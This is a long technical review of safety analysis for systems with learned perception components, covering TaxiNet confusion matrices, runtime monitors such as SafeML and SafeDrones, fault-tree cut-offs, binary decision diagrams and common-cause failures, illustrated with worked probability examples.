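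Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their method on real driving software in a detailed simulator. Using the simulated car's parameters, the method predicted that up to 16 missed frames in a row would be safe, including nine that the tracker bridges. They then removed detections at the worst moment and ran each case 100 times. There were no collisions with 23 missed frames, collisions in 17 per cent of runs with 24, and a collision in every run with 27. The prediction was conservative, mainly because the car accelerated less during the missed frames than the model allowed for.

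They then propose 24 missed frames as the limit for the safety argument. This loses some of the method's advantage, because the figure comes from the simulation rather than the derivation. A hundred runs without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision probability of up to 3 per cent. A limit of 17 would be more cautious.

The backward derivation gives a detector's supplier a clear target that the supplier can test without the rest of the car. But the target applies to one scenario and one design. A higher speed, a different braking policy or a tracker with a shorter memory would change it, so engineers can't put the number 19 in a library for reuse. The derivation is also less automatic than tracing Boolean annotations. Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six driving scenarios but left software support to future work. The derivation doesn't work for systems that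 consist mainly of neural networks, because the signals between the networks have no meaning that a person could write into a specification.

### Confusion matrices in a probabilistic model

Developers routinely summarize a network's test results in a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gave each answer for each true state. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, turned such matrices into a model of an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is heading. For heading, 11,108 test images gave these counts:

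| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives a probability. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network reads its heading correctly with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with these probabilities and combined them with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a Markov chain. They then used the model checker PRISM to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn by more than 35 degrees.

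One step of the published model is easy to check by hand. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but already heading right, so that another right turn would take it past 35 degrees. The controller orders that turn in two cases:

- The network reads the position as central and the heading as left. The probability is 0.842 × 0.107 = 0.090.
- The network places the aircraft left of the line and reads the heading as straight or left. The probability is 0.010 × 0.484 = 0.005.

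The total is 0.095. For an aircraft heading left, the corresponding risk is only 0.006, because the network is much more accurate on left headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference. A single basic event called "wrong heading" would not have shown this difference in risk.

This approach suits automation well. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and if the developers retrain the network, they only have to run the test set again and replace the numbers. But the numbers are not valid for an airport where the images look different. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are representative and that the mix of images does not change over time.

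The model also samples the error at each step independently of the previous one. Real errors often persist, as with the pedestrian in the dark coat, so long runs of the same error are probably more common on a taxiway than in the model.

The same problem affects a run-time check that the researchers added. It discards images that produce suspicious values inside the network and takes another picture. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76 per cent, up from 70 per cent without the check. The published code allows ten attempts before the system gives up. If the attempts were independent, the probability of ten failures would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but low sun that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next nine too.

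Later work loosens some of these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate set of probabilities for each environmental condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes both the true situation and the network's estimate of it in each state of the Markov chain. The next estimate can therefore depend on the last one, so the model can represent an error that persists.

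Engineers can also use test results to design the controller. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present a method for this, DeepDECS, in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*. The method first applies checks to each test image, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8 or whether small changes to the input would alter the answer. Two checks can give four combinations of results, and the method calculates separate error rates for each combination. The network is more accurate on inputs that pass more checks, so the controller can act on those answers and be careful with the rest.

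In Calinescu and colleagues' running example, a robot must have a probability of at least 0.9 of completing its journey without a collision, and spend as little time as possible waiting. The software searches for controllers that meet the requirement and offer the best trade-offs. They call these controllers correct by construction, but the guarantee depends on the quality of the test set used to estimate the error rates. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method so that, after an update of the network, the system can use the new error rates to compute a new controller during operation.

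### Why an error rate is not a failure rate

A trained network's error rate depends on both the network and its surroundings, because the scenes the car happens to encounter determine when the network makes mistakes. Copies of the network make the same mistakes when given the same input, whereas relays of the same type fail at different times. A fault tree doesn't show this difference, since it represents the network's error rate in the same way as a relay's failure rate.

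Suppose the braking system's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 20 at dusk. If a tenth of all encounters happen at dusk, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

If the share at dusk rises to 40 per cent in winter, the rate becomes 0.0206, about three and a half times as high, even though the car has not changed. Rueß and Burton (2022) warn in *Safe AI* that such drift can also bring conditions nobody considered during design.

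Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add a row to the confusion matrix for objects that belong to none of its classes. Their example is a classifier for cars and pedestrians, and they assume that one object in ten is neither. They put the probability that the classifier reports nothing for these objects at 0.7. Such numbers are judgements, since a test set can't contain objects that nobody thought of, but the extra row at least shows readers that the classes don't cover every object.

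Hardware failure rates are usually given per hour of operation, while error rates from test sets are per image or per encounter. A network that processes ten images a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes 36 errors an hour. Whether any of these errors matter depends on how they are spread over time.

### How much testing a low rate requires

If a detector passes n independent encounters without a miss, the true probability of a miss could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to support the value of 10⁻³ for D in the braking model, and about three million to support 10⁻⁶. The 150 frames of a single approach count as one encounter, because they all show the same obstacle in much the same light.

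The rule also applies to the zero in the TaxiNet table. The network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so this error has a probability of zero in the model, but the true value could be as high as 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the aircraft's overall risk, but they left out the transitions that never occurred in the data. Their calculation could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

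Estimating a separate error rate for each operating condition multiplies the amount of data needed. With 20 combinations of weather, light and road type, 3,000 encounters become 60,000. Czarnecki and Kuwajima still prefer this to the search for triggering conditions that ISO 21448 requires. They argue that a miss may come from the background or from image noise that nobody can describe, and that to prove the cause, engineers would need a second image that differs only in that respect. For a safety argument, it is enough to know how often misses occur in each condition and how often the car meets that condition.

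This argument is convincing for calculating risk. But engineers who want to repair the detector still need to know about the dark coat, and if none of the 20 categories covers clothing, averaging will hide the coat's effect.

Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, the car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The researchers estimate each sensor's probability of a miss by adding one to its misses and two to the encounters:

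p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002, p₃ = 3/1,002

The car fails to react if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, so knowing the architecture reduces the number of tests by 99 per cent. This is the best argument for including learned components in a fault tree, because the tree provides the formula for combining the separate test results.

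The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for their first analysis because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar. If one encounter in 10,000 involved spray heavy enough to make two sensors fail at once, the true figure would be about ten times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters would probably contain no such case.

### Estimating trust during operation

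Even an error rate specific to dusk is the same for every image taken at dusk. While the car is driving, software can also estimate how far to trust the network's output for each new image.

Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, tie this estimate to a particular failure mode. In their example, a car follows another and uses a learned model to estimate how much grip the road gives the car in front. The dangerous error is "too low", because the leading car can then brake harder than expected and the gap is too short. They propose two basic ways to respond:

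- A supervisor replaces the estimate with the worst case if the uncertainty about "too low" exceeds a limit.
- A margin selector receives the uncertainty for every possible value and picks one that is high enough to be safe.

In both cases the limit can be fixed or vary with the situation, for instance with speed. Groß and colleagues conclude from simulations that a variable limit improves performance, which they measure by how much the gap between the cars can shrink.

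They also distinguish uncertainty from the probability of failure, using "uncertainty" to mean an upper limit on that probability at a stated level of confidence. At 100 per cent uncertainty, nobody knows whether the estimate is too low, whereas at 100 per cent failure probability it definitely is. A fault tree that uses uncertainty as a probability is therefore conservative, provided the uncertainty estimate is sound.

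### SafeML and SafeDrones

The Hull group that developed HiP-HOPS has worked on monitoring both learned components and hardware. SafeML, which Papadopoulos and others introduced in 2020, measures how much the data in operation differ statistically from the training data. It doesn't require access to the network's internals, so engineers can use it with many kinds of model, but they need each model's training data and have to decide how large a difference is too large. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposes a systematic way to set this threshold and the number of samples, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold tuning as a challenge.

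*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a probabilistic model of a line of automated vehicles following a leader. A neural network classifies speed-limit signs. For each image, SafeML compares the distributions of red, green and blue values with those in the training images of the predicted sign. If the distribution for any colour differs significantly, SafeML flags the prediction as unreliable. A Bayesian network, which links causes and effects through conditional probabilities, combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors.

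Without SafeML, the model still assigned the highest probability, 0.42, to the "fully safe" state when the vehicle misread a sign and drove above the true limit. When SafeML flagged a reading, the probability of the state that calls for a fallback mode rose from 0.04 to 0.54, or to 0.42 if the vehicle was also exceeding the limit it had read.

There is less evidence for SafeML itself, as the published table has only ten cases. SafeML flagged eight, of which six were real errors and two were false alarms. Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe the other two as errors that SafeML missed, although the table lists the same sign as predicted and true in both. They concentrated on misclassified images, so the results do not show how often SafeML would flag correct readings. Such false alarms could be common, because a single picture usually has a narrower range of colours than thousands of training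 images together. SafeML might also miss the pedestrian in the dark coat if the picture as a whole looks like an ordinary street at dusk.

SafeDrones updates a fault tree at run time. In the version published in 2022 (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues), some basic events contain a small model that takes in sensor readings. The battery's failure probability depends on its charge, and the processor's expected life depends on its temperature. With the published values, a processor with an expected life of 1,000 hours at 29 °C would have only about 340 hours at 60 °C.

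Aslansefat and colleagues tried this on a drone that inspects power lines. The software updated the probability of failure every second and would have recommended an emergency landing if it exceeded 0.9. On a normal flight of 750 seconds, the probability stayed below this limit. It jumped when the battery fell below 75 per cent, because the model divides the charge into only four levels. The drone used a neural network to find the poles, but the fault tree in the experiment covered only the battery, the propulsion and the processor. The documentation for SafeDrones still lists these three areas among what the tool evaluates.

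A similar tree for the emergency brake could use a value for D from a monitor such as SafeML. The minimal cut sets would stay the same, so the tool would only have to recalculate the probabilities. Suppose each of the other parts has a 10⁻³ probability of being broken when a pedestrian appears, and the monitor raises D from 10⁻³ to 0.5. The probability of missed braking then rises from about 0.002 to 0.003. The increase is small because the radar still backs up the camera. If fog caused the higher value of D and also weakens the radar, the true risk is greater, but the tool will not include this unless someone has also linked the fog to the radar.

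## How tools cut down the number of failure combinations

Engineers who work by hand mostly leave out multiple failures, such as a learned detector that misses a pedestrian while the radar is broken. Developers of automated tools say that a program has time for them. For automation to solve the problem of multiple failures, three things have to be true:

1. The tool finds every dangerous combination in the model.
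2. The combinations it discards to save time add almost nothing to the risk.
3. People can read what remains.

### Searching forward and backward

A system with n possible failures has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of failures. Walker and colleagues use the example of 1,000 failures, which gives 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four.

A tool that works forward simulates each combination and records the effect. AutoSteve, which does this for electrical circuits, took about an hour and a half to simulate 6,735 combinations in 1997, or 0.8 seconds each. At that speed, the 499,500 pairs would take more than four days and the triples more than four years. Computers are much faster now, but going from pairs to triples multiplies the work by 333, and going on to sets of four multiplies it by another 249.

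The braking model has 11 failure modes, which form 55 pairs. HiP-HOPS works backward, so it finds the four pairs that are minimal cut sets without testing the other 51, which are either harmless or contain a failure that is dangerous by itself. For example, it never tests a broken camera together with a faulty detector, because both are in the same channel and the tree doesn't join them with an AND gate.

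Some tools that use behaviour models can analyse combinations of more than two failures, although Papadopoulos and colleagues consider fault simulation impractical beyond two. In the wheel-brake study, xSAP found more than 600 sets of four faults for a single top event. It could do this because a model checker can examine many combinations together instead of simulating them one by one.

### Why redundancy makes the list longer

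Suppose the car has three separate sensing channels, any one of which is enough to make it brake, and each channel can fail for ten different reasons. The fault tree is small, with 30 basic events, an OR gate for each channel and an AND gate at the top. But it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 minimal cut sets, because each one contains one cause from each channel.

The same growth occurs when working backward. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes the classic procedure as an expanding table. Here, the three OR gates turn one row into 10, then 100, then 1,000. A forward search through all combinations of up to three failures would need 4,525 simulations, so the backward search saves less here than in a system where most combinations are harmless.

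Removing redundant sets helps only a little. If one of the ten causes in every channel is the same power supply, 730 minimal cut sets remain: the supply alone and 729 triples. Adding a fourth channel with ten causes of its own would raise the original 1,000 sets to 10,000, even though it would make the car safer.

Better programming is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. *Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (Rauzy, 2018) explains that calculating a fault tree's exact probability is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and nobody knows a method that does this efficiently in every case. *Quantum Annealing Approaches for Minimal Cut Set Identification in Fault Trees* (Saidi, Deleplanque and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding the minimal cut sets as computationally challenging and investigates whether quantum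 hardware can help.

### Binary decision diagrams

A program can avoid listing every failure combination by storing the fault tree as a binary decision diagram. Each node represents a basic event and has two exits, one for when the event has occurred and one for when it has not. Every path ends at 1 if the system has failed or at 0 if it has not.

For the three-channel car, the diagram can begin with the ten causes in the first channel. At the first cause that has occurred, the path skips to the second channel, because the remaining causes in the first no longer matter. If none has occurred, the path ends at 0. The whole diagram represents the 1,000 minimal cut sets with only 30 nodes.

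The order of the events affects the diagram's size. If the order takes one cause from each channel in turn, the diagram has to keep track of which channels have already failed and needs 110 nodes. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes finding good orders as ongoing research. In tests on 215 fault trees, the paper's program was competitive with existing tools, but its choice of order sometimes led to larger diagrams and longer run times.

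To get the exact probability, the program starts with the event E at the top of the diagram, calculates

p(failure) = p(E) × p(failure if E occurs) + (1 − p(E)) × p(failure if E does not occur)

and repeats this at every node. If each of the 30 causes has a probability of 0.05 and they are independent, the car fails to brake with a probability of 0.065. Adding up the 1,000 cut sets gives 0.125, almost twice as much.

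According to Rauzy, decision diagrams outperform all other methods when the program can build them, but with several hundred basic events or more they may not fit in memory. Engineers who want to see the combinations still have to extract the 1,000 sets from the 30 nodes. If they need only the most probable minimal cut set, they can find it with a logic solver, as Barrère and Hankin (2020) do in *Fault Tree Analysis: Identifying Maximum Probability Minimal Cut Sets with MaxSAT*.

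### What a cut-off leaves out

For large models, most programs discard some of the failure combinations. *Reduced ZBDD Construction Algorithms for Large Fault Trees Analysis* describes two kinds of threshold. A limit on order removes every combination with more than a given number of events, and a probability cut-off removes every combination below a given probability.

Rauzy explains that cut-offs work well if additional failures never repair the system and the components are very reliable. If no event is more likely than 1 in 1,000, a set of four has a probability of at most 10⁻¹². But there may be very many such sets, so their combined probability may not be negligible.

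Suppose each of the 30 causes in the three-channel car has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Each triple then has a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a cut-off of 10⁻⁹ removes all 1,000. The program then calculates a zero probability of brake failure, although the triples add up to 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. If the engineers had described each channel by a single event with a probability of 5 × 10⁻³, the only triple would have had a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ and stayed in the analysis. Rauzy uses the term "model refinement paradox" for this fall in estimated risk as a model becomes more detailed.

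*Can We Trust PSA?* (Epstein and Rauzy 2010, first published in a journal in 2005) gives an example with larger numbers. If a program keeps 1,000 sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and ignores a million with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ each, the true total is 11 times the estimate.

They also tested the usual method on a nuclear accident model with 181 sequences, each describing how an accident could develop as safety systems work or fail. They built decision diagrams for all 181, which gave exact results for comparison. The usual method was wrong in a significant proportion of cases. Cut-offs may not explain all of these errors, because the method also approximates the sums and the cases in which a safety system works. Epstein and Rauzy caution against drawing definitive conclusions from one model.

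In 2018, Rauzy measured the effect of the cut-off on three more models from nuclear power plants. One of them had 2,312 basic events:

| Cut-off | Minimal cut sets kept | Share of the estimate at the lowest cut-off | Basic events that appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 4 | 11% | 11 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 590 | 60% | 149 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 27,543 | 89% | 687 |
| 10⁻¹³ | 682,050 | 98% | 1,464 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 11,459,524 | 100% | 1,919 |

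The last calculation took less than five minutes on an ordinary PC. A cut-off of one in a billion captured 60 per cent of the probability in this model, but 98 and 78 per cent in the other two, so no fixed cut-off is safe for every system.

Engineers can lower the cut-off until the total stops changing, as it nearly does in the table. This check is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the total has settled. In the three-channel car, for example, the total would stay at zero as the cut-off fell from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, then jump to its full value at 10⁻¹⁰.

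A better safeguard is for the program to add up the probabilities of the unfinished combinations it drops. The cut sets that contain a dropped combination cannot together be more probable than the combination itself, so the sum is an upper limit on the missing probability. For the three-channel car, the program would report an estimate of zero and a possible error of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, which would warn the engineers. Epstein and Rauzy wrote in their article that there was no way to ensure the accuracy of a result after a cut-off, but in 2018 Rauzy described this kind of limit as possible for both lists of cut sets and decision diagrams.

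However, the program has to apply the cut-off to the right probability. According to *A Modern Fairy Tale*, cutting branches from a decision diagram by their full probability gives an error of unknown size. A path can have a low full probability merely because it passes through many events that have not occurred, even if the next event on it would cause a system failure by itself. Rauzy's version avoids this by multiplying only the probabilities of events that have occurred.

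Discarding cut sets makes the estimated probability too low, and adding up the probabilities of overlapping sets makes it too high. Weglian (2026) points out in *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial for risk analysts, that the calculated probability will at some point exceed the true one, but that analysts can't determine when.

*Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026) describes a method that reduces the error from adding up cut set probabilities in RiskSpectrum, a commercial program. The program builds a decision diagram for the cut sets that contribute most and uses a simpler approximation for the rest. If the diagram needs too much memory, the program moves more sets into the approximate part. This happens in analyses of strong earthquakes, where many components are likely to fail, so the developers now group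 the less important sets and insert the groups into the diagram. The method starts from a finished list, so it can't restore sets that an earlier cut-off removed.

### AutoSteve's 342 rows

AutoSteve's analysis of a car's exterior lighting shows how much a tool can shorten the list of failure combinations. Price (1997) calculates that the system's 214 single failures could in principle occur in 2²¹⁴ − 1 combinations, or about 2.6 × 10⁶⁴.

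AutoSteve ignores contradictory combinations, such as a wire that is both disconnected and shorted to ground. It multiplies the likelihoods of the failures in each remaining combination and keeps the combination if the product is above one in a billion. This leaves 6,735 combinations, including the 214 single failures.

The 214 failures form 22,791 pairs, so AutoSteve must have dropped at least 16,270 of them at this stage. Each dropped pair, apart from the contradictory ones, has a likelihood of no more than 10⁻⁹, but together their likelihoods could add up to as much as 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Price considers the threshold adequate in practice but gives no total for the discarded combinations.

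The tool then simulates all 6,735 combinations, which is still far too many for an engineer to read. To shorten the report, it compares the effects of each combination with those of its parts. Let D(X) be the set of functions that go wrong because of failure X, either by not working when they should or by working when they should not. AutoSteve removes the pair X and Y from the report if

D(X and Y) = D(X), or D(X and Y) = D(Y), or D(X and Y) = D(X) ∪ D(Y)

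where ∪ means everything in either set. Price extends the same test to larger combinations. After this step, 342 rows remain, of which 214 are single failures and 128 are combinations. An engineer can realistically read a report of this length.

Price's own example of an uninteresting pair shows the risk of the rule. One failure disables the main headlights and another disables the dipped headlights. Together they disable both, which adds no new effect, so the row disappears. But a driver who loses both at night can't switch to the dipped headlights when the main ones fail, and so can't see the road.

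Engineers could prevent this by defining another function, such as "light on the road ahead", which works as long as either set of headlights does. Only both failures together would disable this function, so the pair would have a new effect and stay in the report. In the braking system, the pair {D, R} would similarly disappear if engineers defined the functions "the camera channel reports the obstacle" and "the radar channel reports the obstacle", unless they also defined "the car brakes for the obstacle". HiP-HOPS also needs an engineer to name the combined effect, because it finds {D, R} only after missed braking is chosen as a top event.

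AutoSteve excludes some combinations before filtering because it analyses each electrical subsystem separately. For example, it does not simulate a lighting failure together with a wiper failure. Price acknowledges that some of the worst design problems come from interactions between subsystems.

### Grouping and ranking the results

A tool can make a list readable without deleting anything. Fault tree programs already look for modules, parts of a tree whose events appear nowhere else, because they can calculate these separately. Modules could also help readers. For the three-channel car, one sentence replaces 1,000 rows: the car fails to brake if any of the ten causes in each channel occurs. The six minimal cut sets for missed braking in the original car become:

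K OR P OR ((C OR D) AND (R OR M))

Engineers can also rank the basic events, using measures such as those Weglian describes. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that would disappear if an event could never occur. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event were certain. If every event in the original car has a probability of 10⁻³, the learned detector's miss, D, has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.1 per cent and a risk achievement worth of 2. Improving the detector would therefore barely reduce the risk of missed braking, but that risk would double if the detector always missed.

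Cut-offs can distort these rankings. A cut-off of 10⁻⁵ would remove all four pairs in this car, and D would seem to have no effect even when it is certain to occur. Rauzy warns that the ranking of events can change chaotically with the cut-off. When the list of cut sets is incomplete, Weglian recommends setting the event's probability to 1 and recalculating the model.

Even a partial reading can expose a modelling error. Weglian suggests checking for missing single-point failures and for the symmetry the design should produce. When the engineer forgot the line from the power supply to the radar, the list contained {P, R} and {P, M} but no pair of P with a camera or detector failure. The supply looked like part of the camera channel, which should seem suspicious to an engineer who knows that both sensors need power.

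### What high error rates do to a cut-off

Price argues that many combinations of four or more failures have a vanishingly small probability. This is reasonable for wires and relays, but a learned component may make an error once in 100 uses. The following table shows how many combinations of 30 independent events have a probability above one in a billion:

| Probability of each event | Largest combination kept | Combinations kept |
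|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 events | 8,656,936 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 events | 31,930 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 events | 465 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 event | 30 |

When parts are very reliable, the cut-off leaves only the 30 single failures. If each part has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, a forward search has to simulate 31,930 combinations, which would have taken AutoSteve about seven hours in 1997. With a 1 in 10 chance, the search would have taken 80 days.

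A backward search has less work because it skips harmless combinations, but the cut-off no longer shortens its list either. In the three-channel car, if each cause has a probability of 1 in 100, every triple has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the cut-off keeps all 1,000. At 1 in 100,000, it removes them all, which is harmless because their combined probability is only 10⁻¹². A decision diagram can still calculate the exact result for a system this small, so the remaining difficulty is presenting 1,000 relevant combinations in a form that people can read.

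A limit on order, the number of events in a combination, becomes misleading when a system contains both learned components and hardware. Suppose two learned components each make an error once in 20 encounters, some hardware faults each have a probability of 10⁻⁵, and all these events are independent. Both errors together with one hardware fault have a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, while two hardware faults together have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A limit of two events would keep the pair of hardware faults and discard the triple, which is 250 times as likely.

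The order in which engineers read the report may also need to change. Price lists single failures first, on the grounds that no pair is more likely than any single failure. A pair is never more likely than either of its own members, but it can be more likely than a different single failure. Two independent errors, each with a probability of 1 in 100, occur together with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times that of a hardware fault at 1 in 100,000.

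Uncertain error rates make it harder to choose a cut-off. When Rauzy doubled the probability of every basic event in the three nuclear models, the top event's probability rose by factors of about 10, 26 and 17. In the model from the table above, the number of cut sets with a probability above one in a billion grew from 590 to 12,561. A detector's error rate can change by much more than a factor of two between day and dusk.

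Probability cut-offs also affect fault trees that a monitor updates while the car is driving. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day, and a miss is dangerous when combined with a hardware fault with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The pair has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a cut-off of 10⁻⁹ removes it. At dusk, when the detector misses one pedestrian in 20, the pair is 50 times as likely and well above the cut-off, but the program can't recalculate the probability of a combination that is no longer in its list. Engineers should therefore generate the list using the highest error rate that the monitor can report.

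## Failures that are not independent or not in the model

Even if engineers use the detector's highest error rate, a fault tree program still multiplies it by the probability of the other failure in the pair. The product is correct only if the two failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other. Rankings and cut-offs depend on this assumption and on the model containing the causes that matter.

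### A pair of misses in fog

The minimal cut set {D, M} covers the case in which the learned detector and the radar processing unit both miss the same obstacle. If each misses one obstacle in 100 and the misses are independent, one obstacle in 10,000 is missed by both.

Now suppose that most of the misses happen in fog. Fog is present 5 per cent of the time and raises each miss rate to 15 per cent. For the overall rate to stay at 1 per cent, the rate without fog has to be

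(0.01 − 0.05 × 0.15) / 0.95 ≈ 0.0026

If the misses are independent once the weather is fixed, both channels miss with a probability of

0.05 × 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.0026² ≈ 0.0011

About 1.1 obstacles in 1,000 are missed by both channels, eleven times the product of the two overall miss rates. More than 99 per cent of these double misses happen in fog. Testing each channel separately would not reveal that the failures are linked, because each channel would show a 1 per cent miss rate either way.

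The ranking of the cut sets also changes. If all the other events in the braking model keep their probability of 10⁻³, {D, M} contributes about 5 per cent of the risk of missed braking when D and M are independent. With fog it contributes 36 per cent, more than either the controller fault K or the power failure P.

For any condition that is present with probability f, the calculation can be written as

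P(both miss) = pD × pM + f(1 − f) × ΔD × ΔM

where pD and pM are the overall miss rates, and ΔD and ΔM are the amounts by which the condition raises each rate. If fog does not affect the radar, ΔM is zero and the simple product is correct, however badly the camera suffers. If a condition harms one channel and helps the other, double misses are rarer than the product suggests. This is the mathematical case for combining different kinds of sensor.

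The example is probably too pessimistic about radar in fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, applies fog to the camera and to lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but treats radar as unaffected. Adding radar improved detection at every fog density. Werling and colleagues describe a more realistic problem, which is that radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object from the background.

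Dependence between failures can also make a probability cut-off unsafe. If two parts each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁵, the calculated probability that both fail, assuming independence, is 10⁻¹⁰. AutoSteve would remove this pair because its cut-off is 10⁻⁹. But if one in 100 of the first part's failures has a cause that also disables the second, the true probability is about 10⁻⁷, which is above the cut-off.

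### Adding the common cause to the fault tree

The simplest remedy is to add a basic event that disables both channels. Werling and colleagues mention the beta-factor model, which attributes a fixed share β of each component's failures to such a common cause. In the fog example, β would be about 10.5 per cent. The tree would contain a single-point failure with a probability of 1.05 × 10⁻³, plus a pair of events for the remaining, independent misses.

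An engineer reading the cut sets would notice a single-point failure immediately. But this value of β comes from already knowing about the fog. Without that knowledge, engineers would have to estimate β from joint failures, which Werling and colleagues point out are rare. A test with 1,000 encounters would contain about one joint failure.

Engineers can also include the fog itself. Let F mean that fog is present, and let D₁ and M₁ mean that fog makes the detector or the radar processing unit miss the obstacle. D₀ and M₀ are misses that can happen in any weather. D then becomes D₀ OR (F AND D₁), M changes in the same way, and four minimal cut sets replace {D, M}:

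{F, D₁, M₁}, {D₀, M₀}, {D₀, F, M₁}, {M₀, F, D₁}

Their probabilities add up to 1.14 × 10⁻³, slightly more than the exact result because the sets overlap. The first set accounts for 96 per cent of the total but contains three events. If the tool discards sets with more than two events, only {D₀, M₀} remains, with a probability of 7 × 10⁻⁶. The more detailed model would then be less accurate than the original product of 10⁻⁴.

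Including fog in the model is enough only if the two channels miss obstacles independently in fog. Suppose half of the fog is thin, with a miss rate of 1 per cent for each channel, and half is dense, with a miss rate of 29 per cent. Each channel's average miss rate in fog is still 15 per cent, but both channels now miss the same obstacle in 2.1 cases per 1,000 instead of 1.1.

Werling and colleagues recommend including even a weak influence if it affects several redundant channels, because it may have a large effect on the overall risk. They also look for links beyond the sensors. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and lengthens the distance it needs to stop.

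Some common causes are inside the car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines the sensors' results. It also lists calibration errors, which shift the positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy. A second sensor may give little protection against either.

### Causal Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent these links more directly. It consists of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. For the fog example, the joint probability is

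P(F) × P(D | F) × P(M | F)

where P(D | F) is the probability of a miss by the detector given the weather. The variable F can have the values "none", "thin" and "dense", whereas an event in a fault tree is only true or false. Werling and colleagues consider fault trees useful early in development but often too limited later, partly for this reason.

In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows run from causes to effects. Engineers can therefore use it to calculate what would happen if they changed the system, which may differ from what they would expect from correlations in the test data. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, illustrate this with a camera-based object detector. Its miss rate depends on the weather and on luminance, the amount of light from the object. Their probability tables give these results:

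| Luminance | Miss rate observed at this luminance | Miss rate if engineers could set this luminance in all weather |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

The observed rates make high luminance look best, but this is because bright objects mostly appear in sunny weather, when the detector works better anyway. To remove the effect of the weather, the last column averages the miss rates over the same mix of weather for every luminance:

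P(miss | do(luminance)) = Σ P(weather) × P(miss | luminance, weather)

The "do" marks a value that engineers set rather than observe. If they relied on the correlation and brightened the images, the overall miss rate would rise from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. Shifting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39 per cent. These differences are small, but the correlation would lead engineers to make the wrong change, as would a network that left out the weather.

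Gansch and colleagues also compare a causal network with a fault tree for a system that fails to detect an object mainly when two sensors both miss it. The fault tree treats four triggering conditions as independent: small objects and occlusion (something blocking the view), which affect the first sensor, and dense traffic and distance, which affect the second. In the network, traffic and object size also influence occlusion.

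The researchers ranked the conditions by Birnbaum importance, which measures how strongly the probability of the top event responds to a change in the probability of a cause. Occlusion came third in the fault tree but first in the network. Removing dense traffic would eliminate missed objects in the fault tree but make them only about 3.6 times rarer in the network, partly because the network includes some chance of a miss even in good conditions.

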